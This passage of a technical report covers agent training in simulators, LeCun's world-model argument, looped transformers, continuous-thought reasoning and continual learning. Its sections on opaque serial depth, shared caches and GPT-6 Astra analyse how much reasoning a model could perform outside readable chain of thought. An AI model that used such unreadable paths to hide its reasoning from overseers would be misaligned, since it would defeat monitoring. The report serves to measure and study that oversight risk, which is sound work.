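| Training | Tool Decathlon | MCPMark |
|---|---|---|
| Before simulated training | 32.4% | 21.5% |
| Simulator without special instructions | 31.5% | 24.6% |
| Simulator with special instructions | 36.1% | 33.8% |

The simulator had instructions to return errors, withhold parts of answers or spread results over several pages, along with a description of a successful final state. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of harder practice from that of a better-informed simulator, but it shows that simulation alone was not enough.

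For web search, the team built 1,000 fictional worlds, each with its own database of invented facts. The agent couldn't answer from memory, and its answers could be checked against the database. On WideSearch, a benchmark that uses the real web, the agent's score rose from 34.0 to 50.3. An agent trained with a live search engine reached 45.6 over the same early part of training. The team deliberately left details out of the simulated search results, so the first agent learned to open more pages, while the agent with live search learned to open fewer. The advantage came at least partly from this design, and a developer might get a similar effect by removing details from real search results.

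A stronger agent, with 397 billion parameters, gained less, improving from 70.1 to 74.0. This closed 13% of its gap to a perfect score, compared with 25% for the smaller agent. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but they give some reason to expect smaller gains from this method in frontier models.

Simulators also have to keep track of what has happened. If an agent deletes a file, the file should still be missing 20 actions later. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a simulator that keeps a record of the current state and uses written notes on how the environment behaves. Across nine environments, actions that agents chose in this simulator were more often valid in the real environment than those they chose in simpler language-based simulators.

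### LeCun's argument, premise by premise

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs to develop world models. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* reports that he accepts that language models are becoming very good at writing code. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he was still calling them a dead end for human-level intelligence.

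LeCun starts from the premise that planning requires predicting the consequences of actions, which few researchers dispute. The Qwen Team cites a proof by Richens and colleagues (2025) that any agent able to generalise across a broad enough range of tasks must have learned a world model. But the proof can also be used against LeCun, because a language model that generalises that widely must have learned one too, whatever its training objective. The proof doesn't establish whether today's models generalise widely enough.

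Predicting the next words in a record of commands and their results means predicting what each command did. This makes LeCun's next premise, that language models only predict likely words and don't know how the world works, the weakest part of the argument. When the Qwen Team trained a model to predict only terminal output, its predictions also improved by 11.5 points for programming tools and 11.8 for search. These gains appeared within the first ten training steps, so the model may partly have learned how to present knowledge it already had, but either way it had usable knowledge of what actions lead to.

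He also argues that text leaves out most of what an agent needs to know about the physical world, and the evidence for this claim is stronger. Dreamer 4 learned more useful representations for Minecraft from video than Gemma 3 had from far more data, and V-JEPA 2 controlled a robot arm after little robot training. Transformer adds that a person can learn to drive in about 50 hours, whereas Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles. Waymo's system isn't a chatbot, so this inefficiency is a problem for current AI generally, not just for language models.

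LeCun's last premise is that language models lack lasting memory, though an agent's notes files partly make up for this. His conclusion that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence therefore doesn't follow from his premises as they stand. His narrower claim, that predicting abstract states is a better way to learn physical control, has experimental support.

### Evidence on abstract reasoning

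Dreamer 4, Genie 3 and V-JEPA 2 show progress in games, generated video and robotics. None of their main results tests whether a world model improves a proof or a research plan. VL-JEPA, a JEPA that connects images with language, is closer to the subject of this report. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* reports an efficiency gain: VL-JEPA matched the best models of similar size on visual tasks with 2.85 times fewer decoding operations.

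Mathematics and programming already have exact simulators, such as Lean and Python. A learned model could speed up some of their checks, but finding a promising step is the harder problem, and accurate prediction alone doesn't solve it. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 came from language models, which is strong evidence that such models can sustain long abstract arguments without the kind of separate world model LeCun proposes.

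The games in ARC-AGI-3 test internal simulation more closely. GPT-6 Astra's results on them suggest that a language model can learn to predict an unfamiliar environment well enough to plan in it, at least when the rules are fixed and the model keeps a good record of what it has seen.

Supporters of world models hope to extend them to decisions such as how to enter a new market. A robot can record thousands of movements and their results in a day, but a company launches few products, each under different conditions. Software work is more promising because recorded interactions are plentiful and some irreversible actions, such as deleting a customer's data, are worth simulating first.

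## Recurrent depth and reasoning without words

An agent that uses text to predict the effect of an action has to write the prediction one token at a time. A developer can instead let the model compute for longer before it writes each token. Recurrent depth does this by passing the model's internal state through the same layers several times, and researchers call such a model a looped transformer. Raschka traces the idea to the Universal Transformer of 2018. The idea became a public controversy in September 2026, when a news report linked it to GPT-6 Astra.

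### One token through a looped model

Suppose a model has 4 entry layers, 12 looped layers and 4 exit layers. The entry layers turn each token's vector into a first interpretation of the token in its context, e. The software also sets up a state h, which can start as a copy of e, as zeros or as random numbers. The 12 looped layers update the state, and the result goes back into the first of the same 12 layers. This happens r times:

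h_k = R(h_(k−1), e), for k = 1, …, r,

where R is the looped block. Most designs mix e back in before every pass, so that the original input stays available however much the state has changed. After the last pass, the exit layers convert the state into probabilities for the next token.

With r = 8, the state passes through 4 + 12 × 8 + 4 = 104 layers, but the model has the parameters of only 20. It therefore needs less memory to hold its parameters than a model with 104 different layers, but about as much computation per token. It also normally needs as large a cache, where the software stores attention data from earlier tokens to avoid recomputing it, because each pass produces different data.

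For example, suppose a text lists who reports to whom in a company, and the question is who stands eight levels above Ana. If the looped block has learned to look up one person's manager, each pass can move up one level, and the model reaches the answer on the eighth pass without writing any of the names in between. An ordinary model that worked this way would have to learn the same look-up separately in several groups of layers.

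Looping should help more with reasoning than with recall, because it adds computation but no space to store facts. Raschka describes a 2025 experiment, *Beyond Parameters*, that tested the two separately. Looping left the amount of memorised information nearly unchanged but improved performance on multi-step mathematics problems.

The number of passes can be fixed or vary by token. The open model Nanbeige4.2-3B always runs its 22 layers twice. The Universal Transformer had a small trained function that determined after each pass whether to stop. Mixture-of-Recursions, a 2025 design, uses a router to send some tokens through more passes than others.

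### Feeding back a vector instead of a word

A more radical method removes the words from the chain of thought. In Coconut, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model ends each reasoning step by using its final vector, called a continuous thought, as the input for the next position instead of choosing a token. It writes ordinary text again only when it gives its answer.

Reasoning in vectors is attractive because a token holds very little information. A choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has room for 65,536. A model can't use all that room reliably, but it can carry forward several half-formed possibilities without settling on one word. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* calls the result "neuralese", a language of long lists of numbers that researchers can't yet read.

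A looped model makes a limited number of passes at one position before writing a token, while a model using continuous thought can go through thousands of positions before it writes anything. Looped models are easier to train. In ordinary pretraining the whole text is known in advance, so the hardware can process every position at once. A looped model keeps this advantage because all positions can go through the first pass together, then the second, and so on. With continuous thought, the model can't compute a thought until it has finished the previous position, so it has to compute thousands of them one after another.

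Some designs fall between the two. Raschka describes the Full-bandwidth Transformer of August 2026, which still writes a token at every step but combines it with the previous position's final vector before continuing. In a 1-billion-parameter model, this shortened the written reasoning on a mathematics benchmark without lowering accuracy, but the reasoning was no longer shorter after the model was trained to follow instructions.

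### Opaque serial depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much a model can compute in sequence without writing anything readable. It breaks the computation into elementary operations rather than counting layers, because one kind of layer can do more than another. Each operation is either a function of a single number or an operation on two numbers, such as addition. The depth is the length of the longest chain in which every operation needs the result of the one before. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of only 3, because a machine can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then the last pair.

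The same function can be computed in many ways, so the definition uses the shallowest computation of reasonable size. The size limit rules out a gigantic table of answers to all possible inputs. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between one readable point, such as a token, and the next.

Nobody knows how to find the shallowest method for a real model, but any working method gives an upper limit. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a limit of

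11,322 + 20 × log₂ T,

where T is the length of the text in tokens. At the longest text the model accepts, this comes to 11,662. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20.

Low depth probably rules out some kinds of reasoning. Complexity theorists widely believe, though they haven't proved, that shallow circuits can't solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in reasonable time. Planning in a Markov decision process, the formal setting of most world models, is one problem that appears to need many sequential steps. A model with low opaque depth would have to do such planning partly in its chain of thought, where someone could read it.

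For an ordinary transformer with L layers and vectors of D numbers, the opaque depth grows at most in proportion to L × (log T + log D). The same formula holds for a looped model with separate caches if L counts every use of a layer. With continuous thoughts, the depth is also multiplied by the number of thoughts. The table below shows the difference for a model with 20 stored layers, counting layers instead of elementary operations:

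| Design | Longest unreadable stretch | Whole computation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, immediate answer | 20 | 20 |
| Ordinary model, 10,000-token chain of thought | 20 | about 200,000 |
| Looped to 104 layers, same chain of thought | 104 | about 1,040,000 |
| Ordinary model, 10,000 continuous thoughts | about 200,000 | about 200,000 |

A chain of thought makes the whole computation 10,000 times longer without lengthening the unreadable part. Eight loops make the unreadable part about five times as long, as would stacking 104 ordinary layers. Looping alone is therefore a much smaller change than replacing the words with vectors.

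Opaque serial depth limits what a model could do out of sight, but doesn't show what the model does there. It also depends on a judgement about what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat continuous thoughts as unreadable, though they acknowledge that researchers may find ways to translate them into words. A readable token can also reveal nothing about the reasoning behind it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether a reader can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text alone.

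### When loops share a cache

The figure of 104 is based on each pass having its own cache. In that case, a token on its third pass can use only what earlier tokens had computed by their own third pass, so information cannot move from a later pass to an earlier one.

Separate caches take a lot of memory, so a developer may let several passes share one. The paper on Huginn, a looped research model, describes such an option. If 8 passes rotate through 4 caches, pass 5 overwrites what pass 1 stored. When the model starts on the next token, pass 1 reads the previous token's pass 5 results from that cache. The model can build on them for four more passes, and pass 5 then stores its own results in the same cache for the token after that.

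Each token now adds 4 × 12 = 48 layers to a path that never goes through the written text. After 1,000 tokens, that path can be about 48,000 layers long, even if the tokens are filler. A low number of passes per token therefore doesn't guarantee a low opaque depth over a whole answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that opaque depth also grows with text length in recurrent neural networks, an older design that carries a hidden state from token to token. When a model stores unreadable vectors in memory between conversations, they find that the model's size and the length of the text don't limit the opaque depth.

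This objection is right about what the wiring allows, but there is little evidence either way on whether training would lead a model to use such a path for long reasoning. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing the cache between their two passes, which halved its size, but the model performed worse and they released the version with separate caches.

### Looped models against ordinary ones

Two open models have applied looping at a substantial scale. Huginn-3.5B has 2 entry layers, 4 looped layers and 2 exit layers. Its developers trained it on 800 billion tokens with a randomly chosen number of passes, so users can choose how many to run. With 32 passes, its depth is 132 layers. According to Raschka, scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, largely levelled off after about eight passes, while scores in school mathematics and programming kept improving with more. ByteDance's Ouro loops all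 its layers. Its 2.6-billion-parameter version runs 48 layers four times, for a depth of 192.

Both often matched ordinary models with many more parameters, but every pass also multiplies the cost of training. A fair test has to say what it holds equal. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, trained looped and ordinary models from scratch on the same data. The looped ones stored 28 layers and used them to reach a depth of 112. The Huginn-style model did this with 8 entry layers, 12 looped layers used 8 times and 8 exit layers, and the Ouro-style model ran all 28 layers four times. The scores are percentages:

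| Model | Layers stored | Depth | TriviaQA (recall) | DROP (reading) | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH500 (contest maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, shallow | 28 | 28 | 25.2 | 31.0 | 29.1 | 12.8 |
| Ouro-style | 28 | 112 | 28.5 | 36.4 | 55.0 | 20.8 |
| Huginn-style | 28 | 112 | 29.0 | 40.6 | 60.7 | 27.4 |
| Ordinary, deep | 112 | 112 | 38.8 | 40.9 | 64.2 | 47.6 |

With equal parameters, looping improves performance substantially. The Huginn-style model closed 90% of the gap between the shallow and deep models in school mathematics and 97% in reading, but only 28% in recall. We would expect this pattern if looping adds computation without adding storage. Contest mathematics fits the pattern less well, with 42% of the gap closed. With equal compute, the deep ordinary model beat the looped model on all four tests.

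The gap narrowed when Huang and colleagues switched to a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many small networks and a router selects only a few of them for each token. This lets the model store much more with little extra computation. The looped version had 8 billion parameters and the ordinary one 32 billion, but both had the same depth and compute. The looped model led in reading (59.7% to 56.8%) and school mathematics (83.6% to 80.8%), tied in contest mathematics and was 8 points behind in recall. The ordinary model still led on seven of the ten benchmarks. They trained each model only once, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance.

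### The value of one more pass

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, put a number on the loss from reusing layers. They trained 116 models, all with a depth of 20 layers. The looped ones had 2 entry layers, 2 exit layers and a block that ran 2, 4 or 8 times. They then adapted the Chinchilla formula:

L = E + A / (N_once + r^φ × N_loop)^α + B / D^β.

Here N_once is the number of parameters used once, N_loop is the number in the looped block, and D is the number of training tokens. The exponent φ measures the value of repetition. At φ = 1, running a block four times is as good as having four different blocks, and at φ = 0 the extra passes are useless.

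The fit gave φ = 0.46, with a 95% interval of 0.41 to 0.53. Four passes through one block are therefore equivalent to about 1.9 blocks, and eight passes to about 2.6. A model with 410 million parameters and four passes predicted text as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as one with a billion.

When Schwethelm and colleagues chose the best model size and amount of data for each design, models with more recurrence did steadily worse at the same compute. Compared with an ordinary model, the loss was 0.03 to 0.06 higher with two passes, 0.05 to 0.08 higher with four and 0.09 to 0.12 higher with eight. A pair of runs with about 20 times as much compute gave a gap of 0.061 for four passes, so the disadvantage didn't disappear with scale. These losses are on ordinary web text, and the models were too small to show a consistent difference on mathematics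 and reasoning tasks.

The exponent φ varies with the architecture and training method. Giving the state two parallel channels between passes, a technique called hyperconnections, raised φ to 0.65, and the two-pass model then matched or beat the ordinary one at some budgets. A common shortcut that trains only the later passes lowered φ to 0.38 because the early passes were poorly trained. However, it also saved about 30% of the training compute per token, which allowed training on more data and lowered the loss.

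Parcae, another set of scaling laws from 2026, found lower losses for looped models, which can seem to contradict these results. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* that Parcae compared models with equal numbers of parameters and training tokens. It didn't show that looped models do better than an ordinary model whose size and data were also chosen to make the best use of the compute.

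Chen and colleagues ran that comparison with a separately tuned recipe for each design. On fresh text, the best number of passes was between one and two at every budget. A standard transformer would have needed about 1.26 times the compute to match their two-pass model. But nearly all of this advantage came from a small operation between blocks that rescales the state and adds the entry layers' output again. The figure was 1.25 for an unlooped model with the same operation. Researchers who compare a looped model with a plain transformer can easily attribute to the loop a gain that came from the operation.

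Looping did better when the number of passes increased partway through training. Moving from two passes to four raised the advantage to 1.36, with no more parameters than the standard model. Adding new layers at that point instead raised it to 1.55. Looping is thus a memory-efficient way to deepen a model during training, but new layers are better if there is memory for them.

The balance also changes when text is scarce. Chen and colleagues trained models on the same 100 million tokens ten times over. The best number of passes through the looped layers rose with compute from 1.4 to 6.7, and models with more passes matched the best loss of a larger unlooped model using 2.2 times less compute. Their explanation is that a model memorises its training text in its stored parameters, so extra passes add computation without increasing overfitting. If developers run short of good text, this could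 become a stronger reason to loop than the saving in memory. The models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, and 100 million tokens is tiny by current standards.

The most favourable result at equal compute comes from SMELT, a September 2026 study of mixture-of-experts models with up to 54 billion parameters. SMELT ran the middle half of the layers twice, made the model narrower to offset the extra compute, and added experts to restore the number of parameters. According to Raschka, it estimates from fitted curves that the looped models need 6.8% to 18% less training compute to reach the same loss. This is compatible with the result from Schwethelm and colleagues, whose looped models had as little as 31% of the ordinary model's parameters. Together, the two results suggest that most of the penalty comes from the lack of storage, not from the repetition itself.

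### Trouble at high loop counts

Running the block for hundreds of passes is harder than running it for a few, because small changes in the size of the state compound. A state that grows 10% per pass roughly doubles over 8 passes but grows about 450-fold over 64, while one that shrinks 10% per pass almost disappears by the 64th. The signal that trains the block passes back through the same loop, so it can explode or fade in the same way.

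Rescaling the state between passes and mixing the input back in both limit this. Huang and colleagues used a method from Parcae that multiplies each number in the old state by a factor between 0 and 1 before adding the input. In their Huginn-style model, adding the input again on every pass improved scores on programming and on most tests that depend on details in the prompt, but lowered the contest mathematics score by 3.6 points. They suspect that the repeated input pulls the state back towards the question when a long calculation needs to move away from it.

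Nanbeige's developers found that more than two passes brought small gains, slower training and less stable optimisation. Huginn can run 64 passes, but the best-controlled results favour very few, at least for pretraining on fresh text.

### Small recursive puzzle solvers

Recursion looks most impressive in very small models that specialise in puzzles such as Sudoku. In the Hierarchical Reasoning Model of 2025, one module updates its state quickly while a second, slower module resets the first module's context. The later Tiny Recursive Model does the same job with a single shared network. Chen and colleagues note that such models matched the best systems of their time on some reasoning tasks with far fewer parameters and far less training compute.

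It isn't clear that the two speeds matter. Huang and colleagues cite a test in which the fast module alone solved Sudoku as well as the full model. They also tried a version of the two-speed design in a language model, with one network shared between the speeds. It raised scores on three benchmarks and lowered them on three, and the contest mathematics score fell by 7.2 points.

Unlike frontier models, a solver that has learned one family of puzzles can't read a research paper or repair a program, and it is efficient partly because it doesn't have to learn anything else. HRM-Text, a language model with 1 billion parameters, is a more relevant test. It cost about $1,500 to train and was competitive on reasoning benchmarks with open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. But it learned from questions paired with answers instead of raw text, so the training data may explain the result as well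 as the recursion does. The models it competed with are also small compared with frontier models.

### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

Two days before Astra's launch, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model's performance but would make it reveal less of its thinking. *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, identifies the technique as recurrent depth, which OpenAI was reportedly testing. 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链* quotes The Information's claim that the design could hide some or all of the reasoning.

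OpenAI's Pachocki replied on 2 September 2026 that the depth of the computation graph of the company's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He blamed confused reporting for the alarm, and neither confirmed nor denied that Astra has loops.

His statement fits several designs. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's layer count, but suppose it was 100, Astral Codex Ten's rough guess for current frontier models. Astra could then have up to 200 ordinary layers or 100 layers that run twice, or it could even use the 20-layer design described above, which has a depth of 104. If Pachocki was counting the depth for each token, the statement rules out dozens of passes through a full-sized stack. It also rules out long chains of continuous thought if he was counting the depth between written tokens. But he didn't say how OpenAI counts depth or whether passes share a cache,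 so the statement doesn't settle how long an unreadable path could become over a whole answer.

Later accounts vary in how much they claim. TechRadar's *GPT-6 Astra lays the foundations for a new way of reasoning* presents recurrent depth as a feature of the model without citing a source. Raschka, writing shortly after the launch, considered some form of looping highly likely but stressed that it was unconfirmed and that the depth could equally come from additional ordinary layers. OpenAI has acknowledged that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, which has led to a dispute over the cause and what developers should disclose.

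Nobody has shown that recurrence caused Astra's gains. OpenAI would have to train a similar model without loops, using the same data and compute, and publish the comparison. Astra reaches a given accuracy with fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol, which could mean it does more work internally, but better models often need fewer tokens anyway. Raschka points out that the small GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than Sol for similar results, and nobody attributes that difference to loops.

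The published experiments also suggest that looping would explain a modest part of GPT-6.2 Astra's improvement. SMELT's saving of 6.8% to 18% is equivalent to training an ordinary model with about 7% to 22% more compute. Under the assumptions used earlier, the fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss between GPT-4 and Astra is equivalent to at least a tenfold increase in compute. The long-term research that OpenAI partly credits for its progress could include a new architecture, and the company may have a better way of looping than any published method. But on the public evidence, Astra's strength more plausibly comes mainly from better data and training, as Raschka believes, than from recurrence.

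## Learning after deployment

Looping lets a model compute for longer on each token, but it doesn't change what the model knows. Developers freeze the model's parameters, or weights, before release. If a user corrects a deployed model, it may do better for the rest of the session because the correction is in its context. The next session starts from the same weights, and the correction survives only as saved text or stored context. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues at Google, 2025) compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which people keep old memories but can't form lasting new ones. Continual learning would let the model itself change with experience without destroying what it already knows.

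### Catastrophic forgetting

Suppose a tiny model predicts how many days late a parcel will arrive:

delay = w₁ × heavy + w₂ × abroad,

where "heavy" and "abroad" are each 1 for yes and 0 for no. Both weights start at zero. The model first trains on heavy parcels going abroad, which arrive 10 days late. Every training step raises both weights equally, so they end at 5 each. The model then trains on heavy parcels that stay in the country and arrive on time. Only w₁ affects these predictions, so training lowers it to 0. The model is now right about domestic parcels but predicts a delay of 5 days for the ones going abroad. Weights of 0 and 10 would be right for both, but nothing in the second set of data pushes w₂ up.

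Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Training on both kinds of parcel together finds the right weights, so developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples with new ones. But for a large language model, the old examples run to trillions of tokens, and it is hard to predict which abilities an update will damage.

### Updating weights while reading

Test-time training changes some of the weights while the model is in use. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, use the text the model is reading as training data. After about every 1,000 tokens, the software checks how well the model predicted them and applies

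W_new = W_old − η × (average gradient of the loss on those tokens),

where the gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest and η sets the size of the step. The updates change only the small neural networks in the last quarter of the layers. Each of these layers also has a second, frozen network that protects knowledge from pretraining. Attention reaches back only 8,000 tokens, so the updated weights have to carry anything older.

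The starting weights need to suit this procedure, so Tandon and colleagues ran the same updates during training and adjusted the starting weights to lower the resulting loss. This made training 3.4 times slower than for an ordinary transformer on texts of 8,000 tokens. The slowdown matters because developers usually spend most of their training compute on short texts.

On books of 128,000 tokens, their 3-billion-parameter model predicted the text slightly better than a transformer with full attention and read it 2.7 times faster. Part of the advantage appeared in the first 1,000 tokens, before any update, so it didn't all come from learning. The model was also very poor at exact recall. In three tests of finding a string hidden in 128,000 tokens, it succeeded 3% to 6% of the time, compared with 64% to 99% for full attention. And because it starts each new text from the same weights, it retains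 nothing it learned from earlier texts.

*In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) added a similar method to an existing model, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, and reported better results on contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. Six months later, *Select-TTT* (2026) found that the benefit largely disappeared on realistic questions about long web texts. It attributes this to updating equally on every passage, which lets irrelevant text dilute the useful parts. Updating more strongly on passages related to the question improved the results. But an agent gathering experience for later use often doesn't know what the question will be. Results from a model of 4 billion parameters are also limited evidence of how the method would work at larger scale. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) warns that computing full gradients through every updated layer of a pretrained model would take a lot of computing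 resources.

A model can also train on the one problem it is trying to solve, as AlphaProof did with variants of olympiad problems. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to a single task, such as writing faster code for a processor, with a program scoring every attempt. It reports new records on almost all the problems attempted, and a significant improvement over an earlier method that used the same open model and the same amount of compute. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) reduces the compute needed by training only a small model that proposes strategies for a larger one. Both aim for one excellent solution, so this is closer to search than to learning a general skill.

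### Memories that learn at different speeds

Google's Titans, introduced at the end of 2024, has a separate memory that is itself a small neural network, M. For each token, the model computes a key and a value, and the memory learns to produce the value from the key by reducing

‖M(key) − value‖².

If a text names Ben as Ana's manager, for example, the key might represent "Ana's manager" and the value "Ben". The larger the error, the more the memory changes. *Decision Titan* (2026) explains that Titans processes the text in chunks. Momentum carries part of each change into the next, and a forgetting gate controls how much old content remains.

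Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) rebuilt the design in *Titans Revisited* without Google's code, which had not been released. Their version didn't always beat established methods, partly because it splits its input into chunks, but adding the memory consistently improved results over attention alone. They tested it on filling in missing words, forecasting and recommendations, so they didn't check Google's claims about large language models.

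Hope, the model in *Nested Learning*, has a more elaborate version of the Titans memory, followed by a chain of networks that update at different intervals. If three networks update every 500, 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, a text of 8,000 tokens changes the first 16 times, the second four times and the third once. When new material overwrites information in one network, another may still hold that information. Each network updates only when it is due, which limits the extra computation.

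With 1.3 billion parameters, Hope averaged 58.0% on a set of language and common-sense benchmarks, compared with 56.8% for Titans and 53.4% for an ordinary transformer. It was still worse than the transformer at exact recall, finding an identifier hidden in 16,000 tokens 25% of the time, compared with 41%.

Behrouz and colleagues tested forgetting more directly by having models study two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang, and then translate both into English. A model that relied on its context alone did far worse after studying the languages one after the other than after studying each separately. With three additional levels of memory, the model nearly matched the scores from separate study. This is good evidence that slower memories reduce forgetting, but the sequence had only two languages and the team's largest models had 8 billion parameters. The researchers say they haven't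 solved forgetting in general, because a network of limited size has to lose something to make room for new information.

*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting the network grow. In periodic sleep phases, the model stops taking in new data, activates unused parameters in its slower networks, and trains them to reproduce what the faster networks have learned. It then trains on text it has written itself. The paper reports improvements in continual learning and in absorbing new facts, but every sleep phase requires extra training and the number of active parameters keeps growing.

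### Models that write their own lessons

Training a model on a document once teaches it little. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) describes SEAL, in which the model first rewrites the document as a list of its implications. SEAL then trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, to predict this list. To teach the model to write better lists, the researchers had it write five for each of 50 passages, trained a separate copy of the model on each list, and gave the copies questions to answer without the passage. The model then trained on the list that had helped most for each passage. The researchers ran this process twice.

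The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter model answered correctly without seeing the text, after training on one passage or on 200 together:

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and untrained model's lessons | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's lessons | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

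SEAL's lead over GPT-4.1 on single passages is too small to mean much, but the model clearly benefited from learning to write lessons. In a second experiment, on abstract visual puzzles, the training SEAL chose for itself succeeded in 72.5% of attempts, compared with 20% before it had learned to choose. The test had only eight puzzles, which the researchers selected because the small model could solve them with the right training.

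Judging one lesson took 30 to 45 seconds, so judging the main experiment's 500 lessons one at a time would take about four to six hours. Performance on earlier passages also declined gradually as the model learned new ones. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) continues this work with Qwen3-8B, which is only slightly larger than the original model, so SEAL's value for a frontier model remains unknown.

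### The case for learning from experience

In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that human data would not take AI much further. They want agents that learn over months or years from the results of their own actions. Rewards would come from measurable effects in the world, such as a patient's resting heart rate, instead of a person's opinion of an answer.

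Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed give a deeper reason in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Their "big world" hypothesis is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it. An agent can therefore only approximate the world, and it does best by continually adjusting its approximation to the part it currently faces. Javed gives the example of people who lose the internal sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but over two or three years many learn to walk again by watching their feet. Sutton thinks synthetic data can't replace such experience, because any simulation is tiny compared with the world.

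Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He proposes giving each weight its own learned step size, so that most weights barely move when a new example arrives. The system would also keep adding units with random weights and retain those that prove useful, as the continual backpropagation algorithm does. In the parcel example, small steps would hold both weights near 5, and a new unit that responds only to heavy domestic parcels could learn a weight of −5, which would make both predictions right.

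The example also shows why both parts are needed, since small steps alone would protect the first task by preventing the model from learning the second. The 2024 *Nature* paper on continual backpropagation is weak evidence that the combination would stop a large language model from forgetting, because the paper is mainly about how networks that train on a long series of tasks gradually lose the ability to learn new ones. Javed also says that developers would have to train a new model from scratch with these methods, because an existing one hasn't learned how to learn.

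The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a more practical case in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). He argues that human employees are valuable largely because they absorb context, notice their mistakes and improve over months. He compares using a language model to teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once, then giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. No notes would be good enough for a beginner to play well on the first attempt.

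### The case for notes and retraining

Patel's analogy works best for skills that are hard to put into words. Much of what a new employee learns, such as who approves a purchase or which test often fails for no reason, is easy to write down. The tests of hidden strings show that text has a large accuracy advantage for such material. Zweiger and colleagues chose passages because their model could understand them when given the text, so supplying the passage would probably beat SEAL's 47%.

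The big world hypothesis doesn't settle the matter either, because it implies only that an agent must keep updating something, which could be a notes file. *Continual Knowledge Updating in LLM Systems* (2026) proposes an external memory whose contents strengthen and fade at several speeds while the model stays fixed, though so far it has had only an initial check on Wikipedia text. Javed accepts that context can hold part of what an agent learns but insists that the weights have to change too. Zuzanna Stamirowska similarly describes context and memory as bottlenecks in Lorica (2026), *What Comes After Transformers?*, though she has a commercial interest because her company, Pathway, builds an alternative to the transformer.

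Retraining can cover some of what notes can't. Cursor, which makes a programming editor, updates its autocomplete model with data pooled from many users. Javed counts this as continual learning, and says the large batches avoid the damage caused by training on one example at a time. But he objects that a user who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everyone else's data. Tandon and colleagues add that even a chatbot retrained every hour would be the same for every user at any given moment.

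For now, notes have an advantage over weight updates because the leading model is usually replaced quickly. A customer can give its notes to the next model, but weights learned on top of one model generally don't fit another. Sutton expects developers eventually to copy an experienced agent and let it keep learning instead of training a replacement. That would remove the need to transfer what was learned to a new model, but only if the old agent could keep up with newly trained ones.

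### A test that could separate the two views

An evaluator could give three copies of one strong model the same 200 jobs, in the same order, in a company codebase the model has not seen. The first copy would keep its weights fixed but could write notes and search the full record of its work. The second would have the same tools and would also update its weights. These two copies would get the same total compute, including any used for training. The third copy would have no memory of earlier jobs, so its results would show how much the jobs vary in difficulty.

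If the second copy's lead grows from the first 20 jobs to the last 20, its weights are storing something useful that the notes can't. If the two copies perform equally well throughout, notes are enough for that kind of work. Repeating the test in 50 codebases would give 1,000 late jobs per copy, enough to detect a difference of about 5 points if the results are roughly independent. The evaluator should also repeat some early jobs and run unrelated tests to see what the second copy has forgotten.

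*Learning to Remember* (2026) lists two benchmarks that could be a starting point: MemoryBench and the Arc Continual Learning Benchmark, which tests agents in environments that keep their state between tasks. The experiment with Manchu and Kalamang compared changing a model's weights with putting information in its context, but it didn't test an agent that could write and search notes. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 don't answer the question, because working on a famous conjecture requires little knowledge of any particular workplace.

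### Separate weights, privacy and testing

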